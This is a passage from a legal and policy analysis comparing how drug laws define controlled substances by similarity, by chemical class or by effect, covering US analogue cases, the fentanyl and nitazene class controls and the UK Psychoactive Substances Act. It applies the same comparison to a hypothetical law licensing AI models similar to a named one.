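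Prosecutors can avoid this difficulty by proving that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, which they can do with circumstantial evidence. The examples in *McFadden* are hiding the business, evading the police, knowing that the product gives a high like a controlled drug's, and knowing that customs officers seize it. Collins found evidence of all four in the case of Benjamin Galecki and Charles Burton Ritchie, who ran the spice company Zencense. Galecki told an employee not to carry the product in a truck with an expired registration sticker, in case the police stopped it. Ritchie also explained to a saleswoman what an analogue was.

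This kind of evidence shows that the defendants expected trouble from the police. It's weaker evidence that they knew XLR-11 was an analogue, since people also hide goods they believe are legal but expect the police to seize. The same saleswoman testified that the two men had told her the products were legal. They also wanted to call a lawyer, Timothy Dandar, and a chemist, Adam Libby. Dandar would have testified that he had advised them that XLR-11 was legal under the Act, and Libby that he had advised them that its structure wasn't substantially similar to that of JWH-018. Both intended to invoke their right not to incriminate themselves, and prosecutors declined to give them immunity, so the jury heard neither. Collins held that the trial was still fair.

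The trial judge also told the jury that deliberate ignorance could count as knowledge. Defendants are deliberately ignorant if they are aware of a high probability that a substance is controlled and deliberately avoid learning the truth. The usual example is a courier who avoids looking inside a suitcase. It's harder to say what Galecki and Ritchie avoided learning. The structure of XLR-11 was known, and only a later jury could settle whether it was "substantially similar" to that of JWH-018. Collins thought the jury could infer avoidance from the way the company hid its stock and changed drugs whenever the government listed one.

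The knowledge requirement still helps some defendants. In *Demott*, the Second Circuit held that the Act wasn't too vague as applied to the case before it, but overturned two defendants' convictions because the judge had misinstructed the jury on what the defendants had to know.

### Inferring structure from effect

Iqbal Makkar and Gaurav Sehgal sold incense at their convenience store in a small Oklahoma town. When questions arose about it, they offered to let state police test it and to stop selling it until the results came back. Federal prosecutors charged them anyway, and tried to prove that both men knew the incense was similar in structure to JWH-018 and in effect to marijuana.

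The prosecutors apparently had no evidence that the shopkeepers knew anything about the substance's structure. At their request, the judge told jurors that if the men knew the effect was similar, the jury could infer that they knew the structure was similar too. Gorsuch (2015), in *United States v. Makkar*, held that this merged two separate elements of the offence. Congress had required similarity in both structure and effect, so the prosecution had to prove knowledge of each, but the instruction let jurors treat proof that the men knew about the effect as proof that they knew about the structure.

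The inference is also bad chemistry. Tylenol and aspirin relieve the same aches, but most scientists put them in different chemical groups. The DEA had published guidance saying that JWH-018 has effects similar to marijuana's but isn't structurally related to THC, the main active chemical in cannabis. In an earlier Arizona case, government chemists had called the same inference "not scientifically sound".

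At the appeal hearing, the government argued instead that a defendant need only know about the effect. Gorsuch answered that such proof "is never enough", because *McFadden* requires knowledge of both features or knowledge that the drug is illegal under the drug laws. He also held that the jury should have heard about the offer to have the incense tested, since people who already know the answer have little reason to ask for a test. The court vacated both men's convictions (Justia, *United States v. Makkar*, 2015).

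Gorsuch also doubted whether the Act would survive. He called it "an open question" what counts as a substantially similar structure or effect, and worried that courts would wade "deeper into an analytical swamp" with each new case. He had in mind another law, which the Supreme Court had struck down five months earlier.

### Imagined crimes and real substances

The vagueness doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process. It is meant to give people fair notice and to make legislators settle basic policy choices that police, judges and juries might otherwise make arbitrarily, case by case. A defendant can argue that a law is too vague as applied to his own conduct, or too vague on its face, which would make it invalid for everyone. To win the second argument, the challenger must normally show that the law has no valid application.

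The law that troubled Gorsuch worked rather like an analogue statute for crimes. A felon caught with a gun normally faced up to ten years in prison, but at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Congress defined violent felonies partly by naming burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives. It then added any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered whether possessing a short-barrelled shotgun qualified as a violent felony.

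Earlier rulings required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was, without considering what the offender actually did. Justice Antonin Scalia used attempted burglary to show how arbitrary this was. In a 2007 case, the majority had imagined an armed burglar and a violent chase, while Scalia, dissenting, had imagined a householder shouting "Who's there?" and the burglar running away, and neither version could be proved wrong. Judges then had to decide whether the risk was high enough by comparing the crime with four named crimes whose own risks vary widely. Scalia concluded that the two uncertainties together made the clause too vague.

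Brian Requena and Andrew Raymond, who ran a synthetic cannabis business in Los Angeles, relied on *Johnson* to argue that the drug analogue law was vague on its face because sellers had to predict a jury's opinion about similarity. The Second Circuit rejected this. It had already upheld the law as applied to particular sellers, so the law clearly had some valid applications. It also distinguished *Johnson*, in which the Supreme Court had objected to applying a loose standard to an imaginary crime, because the jury in an analogue case compares an actual substance with an actual scheduled drug.

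A court can order tests on XLR-11 and JWH-018, and the results can narrow the dispute even if they don't end it. It can't order tests on an ordinary attempted burglary, because it has to imagine one. The jury in a drug case still has to decide how much similarity is enough, but it doesn't have to imagine either of the substances it is comparing.

The distinction explains why the Act survives, but it doesn't answer every objection. Scalia wrote that the most telling evidence against the violent-felony clause was "pervasive disagreement about the nature of the inquiry", rather than split decisions about particular crimes. Chemists in analogue trials similarly disagree about what to compare. Both government experts in *Requena* testified that "substantially similar" isn't a scientific term, and both had looked it up in a dictionary. The jurors didn't have to agree on which of six compounds was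 an analogue, as long as each thought at least one was. In *Larson* (2018), an unpublished decision on FindLaw, the Fourth Circuit rejected a challenge that the defendant hadn't raised at trial, but suggested that the question might merit consideration in "an appropriate case".

*Johnson* also gives drafters a reason to name one reference model rather than several different ones. In a passage reproduced by FindLaw, Scalia observed that "shades of red" is clear enough on its own but becomes confusing after a list that runs from fire-engine red and light pink to navy blue. Similarly, if a law names five very different models "and anything similar", the reader first has to work out what the five have in common. An imaginary reference model would be even less clear, and the May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 came close to this because it identified no particular model.

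### A looser test for business regulation

All of these were criminal cases, and courts are more forgiving of vague laws that regulate businesses. The main authority is the Supreme Court's *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982). Hoffman Estates, a village in Illinois, required a $150 licence to sell anything "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Violations carried a fine of $10 to $500 a day. The owner of Flipside, a shop that sold records, jewellery and pipes, asked which goods the rule covered, and the village's attorney advised him to clear part of the store "for his protection". He did, and Flipside then sued.

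Justice Thurgood Marshall explained that the Constitution doesn't require every law to be equally clear. Economic regulation faces a looser test because its subject is often narrower and because businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and may be able to ask the regulator what it means. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil, since the consequences of a mistake are less severe. A knowledge requirement can also help a law survive a vagueness challenge. But a law that threatens free speech or another constitutional right faces a stricter test.

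The village conceded that its rule was "quasi-criminal", although the fines were nominally civil, so Marshall applied a relatively strict test. The rule still passed because it clearly covered some of Flipside's stock, such as roach clips, which hold the end of a cannabis cigarette. The Supreme Court struck down a loitering law in *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), pointing out that it was a criminal law with no knowledge requirement, unlike the business regulation in *Hoffman Estates*.

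McCarl (2014) found that courts routinely reject vagueness challenges to economic regulation, even when it carries criminal penalties. But Scalia cited a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on grocers charging an "unjust or unreasonable rate", although $1,000 for a pound of sugar would plainly have been both. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, criticises *Hoffman Estates* for relying on blunt categories, and the legal scholar Johnson (2023) argues that the usual test of fair notice and arbitrary enforcement "hardly explains" the outcomes of the Supreme Court's cases. It is therefore uncertain how courts would rule on a vagueness challenge to a new kind of law.

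### A developer accused under a similarity law

Suppose Congress requires a licence to release any model "substantially similar in capability to Claude Mythos 5". A developer trains a model from scratch and releases it without a licence. It matches Mythos at coding and mathematics but is much worse at finding security flaws in software, and experts disagree about whether the two are substantially similar.

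In the criminal version, anyone who "knowingly" breaks this law faces prison. Prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the models are similar and that the developer had the required knowledge. An email from the chief executive saying "this one is covered, so leave the scores out of the announcement" would be strong evidence that the developer knew the law applied. Without such an email, prosecutors might have only the developer's test results, which prove that it knew the scores but not necessarily that it thought them close enough to count as substantially similar. If the developer had commissioned an honest outside comparison that found the models different, it would have a good defence, provided the jury heard the evidence. If it had cancelled the comparison because its engineers expected a close match, the prosecution could argue deliberate ignorance, and more convincingly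 than against Zencense, because this developer had a test it could have run.

*Makkar* would matter if Congress had also required similarity in design, as the drug law requires similarity in structure. Models with different designs can get the same scores, so the scores wouldn't prove that the developer knew its design was similar. The developer might not even know how Anthropic designed Mythos.

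The developer could also argue that the law is too vague. *Johnson* wouldn't help it much, because both models exist and experts can compare them if Anthropic gives them access. The developer's better argument is that the law doesn't say which tests count, or how to weigh strong coding against weak security work. Defendants in the drug cases have usually lost similar arguments, and this developer probably would too, though it would have a better chance than a developer whose model equalled Mythos on everything.

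In the civil version, an agency fines the developer $10 million. Congress can leave out the knowledge requirement, and the agency normally has to show only that similarity is more likely than not. The vagueness argument is weaker here because the developer is a business that could have read the law and asked the agency about it. The argument would be stronger if a court found the penalty severe enough to call quasi-criminal, or accepted that publishing a model is protected speech.

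The civil law would therefore be easier to defend in court, but harsher on an honest developer, which would have to pay even if every expert it consulted had said the models were different. An agency could remove much of this unfairness by ruling on a model before its release, as long as it disclosed its threshold. The village of Hoffman Estates let shops ask for an official interpretation of its licensing rules, but Flipside sued without asking for one.

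## Fentanyl and nitazenes: controlling a whole class by its chemical structure

A legislature can control unlisted drugs through a class definition, which names a core chemical structure, lists the changes a chemist might make to it, and covers every substance that results, whether or not anyone has made it yet. The reference is still a named drug, but the law defines in advance what counts as similar instead of leaving that to a jury. Britain has controlled fentanyl's relatives this way since 1986, the year the US Congress chose a "substantially similar" test instead. The United States adopted a class definition for them in 2018.

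### Five changes to fentanyl

The fentanyl molecule is built around piperidine, a ring of five carbon atoms and one nitrogen. That nitrogen carries the phenethyl group, a two-carbon chain that ends in a ring of six carbons. A second nitrogen, attached to the opposite side of the piperidine ring, carries another six-carbon ring (the aniline ring) and the three-carbon propionyl group. Propionyl is one of many acyl groups, in which the first carbon has a double bond to an oxygen atom.

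The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), usually called the HALT Fentanyl Act, defines a "fentanyl-related substance" as one that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five changes.

| Change | Part of fentanyl | What the chemist does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ring at the end of the phenethyl group | Replaces it with any other single ring |
| B | Phenethyl group | Adds any of eight kinds of chemical group, such as an alkyl (a carbon chain) or a halogen atom |
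| C | Piperidine ring | Adds any of ten kinds of chemical group |
| D | Aniline ring | Replaces it with any single aromatic ring |
| E | Propionyl group | Replaces it with any other acyl group |

Underground chemists in the early 1980s used two of these changes. Alpha-methylfentanyl, known in California as "China White", has an extra methyl group on the phenethyl chain (change B), and 3-methylfentanyl has one on the piperidine ring (change C). A chemist can also combine changes, so the class is very large. If each of the five changes had only five options, plus the option of leaving that part alone, there would be 6^5 − 1, or 7,775, possible molecules besides fentanyl itself.

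Phenyl fentanyl, for example, has a full chemical name ending in "N-phenylbenzamide" (DEA, 2021), where fentanyl's ends in "propanamide". A six-carbon ring has replaced the last two carbons of the propionyl group. The result is still an acyl group, so this is change E, and phenyl fentanyl meets the definition.

Benzylfentanyl falls outside the class definition. It differs from fentanyl only in having one carbon instead of two in the chain between the piperidine ring and the outer ring. Change A replaces the outer ring and change B adds to the phenethyl group, but no change on the list shortens the chain. The omission was deliberate. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recounts that the DEA scheduled benzylfentanyl in 1985 because of its structure, then removed it a year later after finding no evidence that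 anyone would abuse it. Benzylfentanyl has since come under lighter controls because traffickers can use it to make fentanyl.

Benzylfentanyl is outside the class and phenyl fentanyl is inside it, yet benzylfentanyl is closer to fentanyl by atom count. It has one carbon and two hydrogens fewer than fentanyl, while phenyl fentanyl has four more carbons. A jury asked which is more similar to fentanyl might well choose the wrong one. The drafters avoided this by using what pharmacologists already knew about related compounds to decide which changes to list. Because the changes are listed, prosecutors don't have to prove anything about a drug's effect at trial.

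The class excludes drugs that the government has already listed by name. Fentanyl itself stays in Schedule II. Phenyl fentanyl is also excluded because the DEA listed it and nine others individually in Schedule I, in *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2021).

### From an emergency order to a statute

Before 2018, the DEA listed new fentanyl variants one at a time, and each temporary listing typically took more than a year. The DEA used its emergency powers to place the whole class in Schedule I for two years from 6 February 2018, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" (DEA, 2018).

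The agency couldn't easily make the order permanent by itself. It would first have needed a scientific and medical evaluation from the Department of Health and Human Services, which doubted that it could evaluate thousands of substances at once, many of which nobody had ever made. Congress can schedule a drug without one. It extended the order several times, and on 16 July 2025 the HALT Fentanyl Act made the 2018 definition permanent.

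The Act also lets the Attorney General publish a list of substances that meet the definition, but a substance that meets it is illegal even if it isn't listed. The DEA (2019) had already published a similar list of five substances that its order covered. Such a list gives chemists and laboratories better notice without narrowing the law.

China introduced its own class control on 1 May 2019, after pressure from the US government, which regarded China as one of the two main sources of illicit fentanyl. The Chinese definition has four permitted changes instead of five, but US officials considered it slightly broader than their own.

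### Fewer new fentanyls

The DEA identified 26 new fentanyl analogues from the start of 2016 to January 2018, or about one a month. In the 30 months after the class order, up to the end of July 2020, it identified 12, or one every two and a half months. The later analogues also turned up much less often. Forensic laboratories reported acryl fentanyl, one of the older analogues, 2,149 times in 2016 and 2017, more than four times their total for all 12 of the newer ones.

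GAO also counted laboratory reports of fentanyl analogues not named in any schedule. These fell from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019, a drop of 89 per cent. Most of that drop came from moving compounds from one category to another. Shortly before the class order, the DEA had listed 11 analogues by name, so the later count leaves them out. Laboratories reported those 11 analogues 5,065 times in 2018 and 2019. Adding them back gives 5,852 reports, a drop of about 17 per cent.

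GAO did not try to establish what caused either decline. It had only two years of data after the order, and during those years the DEA also listed the 11 analogues, China introduced its class control, and the trade was shifting from China towards Mexico. Between fiscal year 2018 and the first ten months of fiscal year 2020, US customs seizures of fentanyl and its analogues arriving from China fell from 352 to 10, while seizures from Mexico rose from 220 to 669. Seizures from China had begun to fall well before the Chinese law took effect, perhaps because manufacturers expected it. Traffickers with a steady supply of ordinary fentanyl from Mexico may have had little use for an unusual variant, whatever its legal status.

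Few people went to prison because of the class order. Federal prosecutors had used it in eight cases by December 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* counts two people sentenced for trafficking in these substances in the 2019 fiscal year and one in 2020, compared with 895 and 1,023 for fentanyl. If the order reduced the number of new variants, it must have done so mainly by removing the reason to invent them. Law enforcement officials gave GAO this explanation, and it is plausible because a variant that carries the same penalties as a listed drug offers no legal advantage. The fall from 26 to 12 is consistent with that explanation, but also with dealers finding it cheaper to sell fentanyl.

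### Nitazenes

Drug researchers first made nitazenes, a separate family of opioids, in the 1950s. No country has ever approved one as a medicine, and the DEA says they can be as potent as fentanyl or more so. Their core is benzimidazole, two joined rings containing two nitrogen atoms, and a single carbon links it to a third ring. All five changes in the US definition keep fentanyl's piperidine core, so no combination of them can turn fentanyl into a nitazene.

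Nitazenes reached the recreational drug market in 2019, according to the DEA (2026), a year after the American class order and the same year as China's. The dates are consistent with chemists moving to nitazenes because the law had closed off fentanyl's relatives, but they can't show why any supplier switched. There was no wholesale move to nitazenes in the United States. A drug-checking laboratory at the University of North Carolina reports in *Nitazene Changes* that they remain "a minuscule part" of what it sees, and that methamphetamine and fentanyl are the most common drugs. The laboratory tests samples from many states, but far more from some than others. Its results would still fit a smaller shift by the people who used to sell unlisted fentanyl variants.

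The evidence of substitution from China is somewhat better. In June 2025, when the government announced it would control all nitazenes as a class, Shan Yehua, the deputy head of its narcotics office, said officials had detected new substitutes for substances they had controlled a year earlier (Wang, *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*, 2025). The class control took effect on 1 July. By then the UN Office on Drugs and Crime had recorded its 30th nitazene (*Announcement of class scheduling of 'nitazene' analogues*, 2025).

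In January 2025, Britain brought nitazenes as a class under the country's heaviest drug penalties through *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2024*. The government's scientific advisers, the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), had recommended a class definition in 2022 and then had to keep revising it. In December 2023 the ACMD widened the draft to cover compounds resembling ethyleneoxynitazene. The ACMD (2024) revised it again after laboratories detected aminoisotonitazene in Britain and research suggested that another modification, still hypothetical, would keep a nitazene potent.

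Nine months after the definition became law, the ACMD (2025) reported two more nitazenes that fell outside it, ethylene etonitazene and ethylene isotonitazepyne. In both, the link between the core and the third ring has two carbons instead of the usual one. Benzylfentanyl differs from fentanyl by the reverse change, from two carbons to one. The drafters deliberately left that change out of the fentanyl definition because they knew it produced a drug nobody wanted, but they hadn't allowed for a change in length with nitazenes. The council proposed a further clause to cover the longer link and related variants "that may appear in the future".

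The United States still lists nitazenes by name and has no class control on them in force. The DEA (2025) added seven by temporary order in October 2025, and in January 2026 it made the listing of two others permanent. Senators proposed a class definition in the *Nitazene Control Act* (2025), and a House committee approved a similar bill in July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Three Latta measures pass Energy and Commerce Committee* (2026). Until Congress passes one of these bills, prosecutors who find an unlisted nitazene can try to prove that it is an analogue of a listed one.

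### Orphines

Another family of opioids, the orphines, has already appeared. Paul Janssen, who also developed fentanyl, explored them as painkillers in the 1960s but gave priority to fentanyl. In April 2026 the ACMD (2026) warned that suppliers were exploring orphines as alternatives to fentanyls and nitazenes, "as these are increasingly coming under international control". Two of them, cychlorphine and spirochlorphine, are reportedly about as potent as fentanyl or more potent. English authorities have confirmed more than 15 deaths involving orphines since the spring of 2025, and the UN has records of 60 American post-mortem cases involving cychlorphine alone.

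The council's statement about motive is the most direct evidence that class controls push suppliers into new families, but the expert advisers who made that judgement didn't explain how they knew what suppliers were thinking. The timing doesn't fully support it either, because brorphine, the first orphine to catch on, went on sale shortly after a scientific paper described it in 2018, years before Britain or China controlled nitazenes as a class. Suppliers seem to have been trying several families at once. Class controls may have influenced which ones they kept selling, and the recipes in Janssen's publicly available patents and papers probably mattered too.

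Germany's 2026 regulations include a class definition for orphines. It covers some variants that nobody has yet reported, but it misses etodezitramide, which several European websites were advertising and a Welsh testing service had already found. Etodezitramide is reportedly many times as potent as fentanyl. The ACMD proposed two definitions that would include it.

### Harmless and useful compounds

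A definition based on structure will also cover harmless substances and some that might be beneficial, because small changes to an opioid can have large and unexpected effects. Naloxone, which reverses overdoses, closely resembles oxycodone, an opioid that causes them. GAO counts 31 fentanyl analogues that would fall within the class if the DEA hadn't listed them by name, and five are in Schedule II because they have medical uses. Researchers worry that the thousands of untested members of the class include similar medicines that nobody will now discover.

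By March 2021 the health department had evaluated 15 members of the class and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. This is reassuring about the drugs on the street but is weak evidence about the rest of the class. The DEA chose the 15 from substances found in police laboratories, and traffickers don't sell fentanyl variants that have no effect.

Because prosecutors don't have to prove any effect, a defendant could go to prison over a powder that does nothing if it falls within the class. Under the HALT Fentanyl Act, the mandatory minimum sentences that Congress had set for fentanyl analogues also apply to the class. These depend on the weight of the whole mixture, so a trace of a fentanyl-related substance in a large bag can trigger them. Civil rights groups had also objected to class control on broader grounds, arguing in a 2021 appeal to Congress and the Biden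 administration that rising prosecutions had reduced neither deaths nor the supply of drugs (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

Removing a harmless substance from Schedule I requires evidence that researchers can't gather without permission. Researchers described this to GAO as a "catch-22". The DEA replied that it had approved all 28 applications to study fentanyl-related substances, and the median wait after a complete application was 56 days. But researchers also need approval from their state and their institution, which can bring the total wait to more than a year. The count of approved applications also leaves out everyone who decided not to apply. One scientist at a small institution told GAO that he had no registration because he couldn't manage the process without administrative support.

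Congress addressed some of this in the HALT Fentanyl Act. Scientists with a registration for Schedule I or II research can begin work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after notifying the government, and the DEA must respond to applicants without a registration within 45 days. Researchers can keep studying a substance that the government moves into Schedule I if they already hold a Schedule I registration and apply within 90 days. Colleagues at the same institution can share a registration, and a laboratory can make small quantities for its own research without a manufacturer's licence.

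But the faster procedures are only for projects that certain federal departments fund or conduct, or that already have permission to test a drug in people. They don't help a privately funded chemist who wants to find out whether an obscure fentanyl variant has any medical use, though that kind of early research could lead to another naloxone. The Act also provides no quick way to remove a substance that proves harmless. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) notes that several competing bills did. A working group of federal agencies had recommended one in 2019, with a 90-day deadline for substances that have no potential for abuse.

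### A boundary that everyone can see

A class definition is far easier to prove in court than similarity. A forensic chemist identifies the molecule, compares it with the definition's list of changes and reports whether it fits. Chemists might occasionally disagree about a term such as "acyl group", but they can settle that with a textbook, unlike the question of whether XLR-11 was "substantially similar" to JWH-018. Federal prosecutors told GAO about one substance that counted as an analogue in two trials but not in a third. Some prosecutors avoid the analogue statute whenever they can by charging the defendant over another drug in the same seizure.

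Controlling the class by structure also gives better notice to people who know what they are making. A chemist can check a planned molecule against the five changes before buying ingredients. The prosecution must still prove knowledge, but a manufacturer who knows which molecule is in the packet can no longer argue that he thought it wasn't similar enough to a controlled drug. People further down the supply chain gain much less. A street dealer is unlikely to know more about a drug's contents than federal agents, who told GAO that they usually can't tell whether a seizure contains a fentanyl-related substance until the laboratory results come back.

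The same clarity helps anyone who wants to stay just outside the law. Chemists anywhere could learn from the British definition of nitazenes which modifications were illegal in Britain and, by implication, which were not. The uncertainty of the analogue statute is unfair to honest businesses, but it makes the limits of that law harder to exploit. The United States has both kinds of law, so a fentanyl variant that falls outside the five changes may still be an analogue. Neither kind works well against the first member of an entirely new family, because both require a structural resemblance to a substance already on the schedules.

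The closest equivalent for AI is a rule that covers models derived from a named one. It would miss an equally capable model trained from scratch, just as the definition of fentanyl-related substances misses nitazenes. Regulators would then have to notice the new model and write another rule.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by defining a class partly or wholly by effect. In 2012 Congress controlled synthetic cannabinoids by combining five structural families with a requirement that the substance act on the cannabinoid receptor. The receptor requirement excluded inactive compounds, but XLR-11 belonged to none of the five families, so the DEA had to list it separately the following year. A 2019 bill would have dropped structure and put "mu opioid receptor agonists", the drugs that act on the body's main opioid receptor, into Schedule I as a group, which would have covered fentanyls, nitazenes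 and orphines. DEA officials told GAO that they had kept effect out of the fentanyl definition because nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until someone had tested it.

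## The UK Psychoactive Substances Act: a ban defined by effect

The UK's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines the substances it covers entirely by their effect, an approach American officials rejected for fentanyl. It bans the supply of anything "capable of producing a psychoactive effect in a person who consumes it", unless the substance is on a list of exemptions. The definition uses no reference drug or core chemical structure.

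Britain already had the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, which sorts controlled drugs into Classes A, B and C. But the UK Police Law Blog explains that the Act's lists couldn't keep up with new formulations, which "head shops" on high streets sold as "legal highs". The government wanted to end those sales and what it called a game of "cat and mouse" with the chemists.

### A wide ban with named exceptions

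Under the Act, a substance is psychoactive if it affects mental functioning or emotional state "by stimulating or depressing the person's central nervous system". The effect doesn't have to be strong or harmful. Caffeine would qualify, so Parliament exempted it. Caffeine would also have qualified under the reading of the American law that Judge Babcock rejected.

Schedule 1 of the Act also exempts alcohol, nicotine, tobacco, ordinary food, medicinal products and drugs that the 1971 Act already controls. Health care and approved research have their own exemptions. Ministers can add to the list if they consult the ACMD and win a vote in both Houses of Parliament, but they can't remove the exemptions that Parliament wrote. Alcohol is on the list because Parliament didn't want to ban it, not because of its pharmacology.

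Producing, supplying, importing or exporting a psychoactive substance for people to consume carries up to seven years in prison. Possessing one for personal use is a crime only in prisons and other places of detention. A supplier can be guilty without knowing that the substance is psychoactive, if he "ought to know or suspect" that it is. That is harsher than the American rule in *McFadden*, which requires actual knowledge. But the British supplier also gets better notice, because he only has to consider the product's effect on his customers, which is usually why they buy it, and not whether two molecules are alike.

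### Proving the effect

Prosecutors still have to prove that a particular powder is psychoactive. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) describes the procedure. A forensic laboratory identifies the powder by matching it to a reference standard, a sample of a known chemical. If scientists have already tested that chemical in vitro (in laboratory glassware rather than in people), a government laboratory supplies statements about the tests and an expert witness statement. If they haven't, the police must commission the tests before deciding whether to prosecute.

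For a synthetic cannabinoid such as those in "spice", the relevant test shows whether the compound activates CB1, the brain receptor through which cannabis works. The test uses cells in a dish, so an expert has to connect the result to an effect on a person's mind, most naturally by pointing out that known drugs that activate CB1 make people high. The evidence therefore still relies on comparison with known drugs, although it is no longer in the statute. This comparison is much narrower than the one in the American trials, because the expert only has to say what the compound does at a receptor.

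Defendants in several spice cases argued that such tests didn't prove a psychoactive effect. Crown Court judges ruled against them, though a Crown Court ruling doesn't bind other courts. Prosecutors don't legally need a study in humans, according to 25 Bedford Row's *A Highlight of Recent Drugs Case Law* (2018), a barristers' briefing. The words "capable of" presumably help, since they mean the prosecution doesn't have to prove that any customer got high.

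Scottish criminal law requires corroboration, and the Home Office didn't have evidence packs that met this requirement until May 2017. Prosecutions in Scotland therefore began a year after the Act came into force.

### Poppers and laughing gas

Poppers are small bottles of alkyl nitrites, liquids whose vapour gives a rush lasting a few minutes. The vapour also relaxes smooth muscle, which is why many men who have sex with men use it. Ministers assumed throughout the bill's passage that it would cover poppers. In March 2016, two months before the Act took effect, the ACMD (2016) advised that it didn't.

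The council explained that nitrites widen the blood vessels and that the brain perceives the increased blood flow as a rush. The vessels lie outside the blood-brain barrier, which separates the bloodstream from brain tissue, so the council classed the effect as peripheral. In its view, a psychoactive substance acts directly on the brain, though it acknowledged that the Act's definition wasn't explicit on this point. Six days later, the responsible minister accepted this reading in *Psychoactive Substances Act and the alkyl nitrites ("poppers")* (Bradley, 2016). Bradley understood poppers to have "unique indirect effects" and expected no further implications for the Act.

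The following year, defendants used the ACMD's reasoning about poppers to argue that the Act did not cover nitrous oxide, or laughing gas. Hospitals use the gas to relieve pain, caterers use it to whip cream, and people inhale it from balloons to get high. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reported that in August 2017 two Crown Court judges threw out prosecutions for supplying it because they thought it was an exempt medicinal product. Four other defendants took that argument to the Court of Appeal. According to 2 Hare Court (2017), another set of barristers, they added a second argument just before the hearing on permission to appeal. It came from a report by Professor David Nutt, a former chair of the ACMD, and was that nitrous oxide affected the central nervous system only indirectly, as the council had said of poppers.

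In *Chapman & Ors* (2017), the Court of Appeal refused to admit Nutt's report. It also rejected the argument that the canisters were medicinal products, because they weren't made for medical use and the defendants meant to supply them purely for recreation. The exemption therefore depends on what a canister is for, so the same gas can be exempt in a hospital and illegal at a festival.

The argument about indirect effects returned in *R v Rochester*. In August 2018 the Court of Appeal rejected that too, holding that the Act covers indirect effects as well as direct ones. This seems the better reading, since the definition requires a substance to stimulate or depress the nervous system but doesn't specify how, though the government's scientific advisers and the minister had read it the other way. One man caught at a festival in 2017 with 1,709 canisters waited for the *Rochester* judgment before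 serving his defence statement. He later pleaded guilty, and his lawyers said in mitigation that he had honestly believed nitrous oxide wasn't a psychoactive substance, according to CrimeLine's *Halpin* (2019).

*Rochester* also brought poppers within the Act. Shops kept selling them as room deodorisers and boot cleaners, often labelled "not for inhalation", and the ACMD's *Alkyl nitrites* (2024) reported no known prosecutions. The council recommended exempting them because anyone who sold them, or even shared them with a partner, was at legal risk. By then it had come to think that nitrites might act directly on the brain, because they release nitric oxide, which carries signals between nerve cells. If the court had adopted the distinction between direct and indirect effects, further research on nitric oxide could have changed the legal status of poppers.

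Writing an exemption was a political problem as well as a scientific one. The ACMD worried that other groups would ask for exemptions too. Fiona Measham, a criminologist quoted in the University of Liverpool's *New research into poppers highlights problematic proposed drugs policy*, argued that if ministers considered how the Act affected gay men, they should do the same for other groups, including those defined by race, age and class. The government had published no response by August 2024, when the ACMD last updated its report.

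After seven years of argument over what nitrous oxide did to the nervous system, the government listed it by name in November 2023 as a Class C drug under the 1971 Act, against the ACMD's advice. Possession without a legitimate purpose became a crime, and the maximum sentence for supply doubled to 14 years. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that the gas affected the mind, only that the canister contained it.

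### Shops, users and deaths

The Act required ministers to review it after 30 months. The Home Office compared figures from before and after May 2016, and warned that a nationwide ban leaves no unaffected region for comparison. Judging whether the Act caused any change therefore means considering the timing of the change, earlier trends and whatever else happened that year.

The evidence on shops is the strongest. Within six months, police forces counted 31 head shops that had closed and 332 retailers that had stopped selling legal highs. Of 104 British websites on the ordinary internet, 68 closed or dropped the products as the ban took effect, and 17 said they were moving to other EU countries. Only three were still active in August 2017. One police officer recalled that 14 of the 24 shops in his area closed in the week before the Act came into force, before anyone had delivered a warning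 letter. It's hard to think of another reason for shops to close that week. In Scotland, though, an enforcement operation had almost ended the retail trade by late 2015, so the police could sometimes close shops without a new law.

Use also fell. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year dropped from 0.7 to 0.4 per cent, or from about 244,000 people to 143,000. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a drop that large. Use of other illegal drugs didn't fall over the same period, so a general move away from drugs doesn't explain it either. The Home Office concluded that the Act had probably caused the reduction. But the survey covers only households, so it misses prisoners and most homeless people, who were among the heaviest users of spice. In English prisons and other secure settings, the number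 of adults in treatment for these substances rose by a third, from 3,609 to 4,816. The survey counted nitrous oxide separately, and use of it barely changed.

The figures on deaths are much harder to interpret. In England and Wales, deaths involving substances the Act initially covered fell from 42 in the year before it took effect to 30 in the year after, but counts this small can differ by 12 through chance alone. In Scotland such deaths rose from 125 to 304, mostly because of etizolam, a sedative related to Valium that people often took with heroin or methadone. The Act clearly didn't stop people from taking etizolam, but it may not have made matters worse, since these deaths had already risen from 46 to 125 in Scotland the year before.

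By the end of 2017, prosecutors in England and Wales had brought 261 cases under the Act, and prosecutors in Scotland had brought 11 by March 2018. These 272 cases had led to 183 convictions. In 2017 alone, England and Wales had 215 prosecutions under the Act and about 42,000 under the 1971 law. The gap is partly because the Act has no ordinary possession offence, and partly because officials moved the most common synthetic cannabinoids into Class B in December 2016.

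In its review, the Home Office judged that the Act had achieved most of its aims. The campaign group Transform, in *Psychoactive substances act* (2018), read the review as an admission of failure, because street dealers had taken over the trade and new drugs kept appearing. The Home Office agreed that the Act hadn't stopped suppliers from introducing new drugs. Its monitoring programme found eight substances new to Britain in 2016/17, the same number as the year before.

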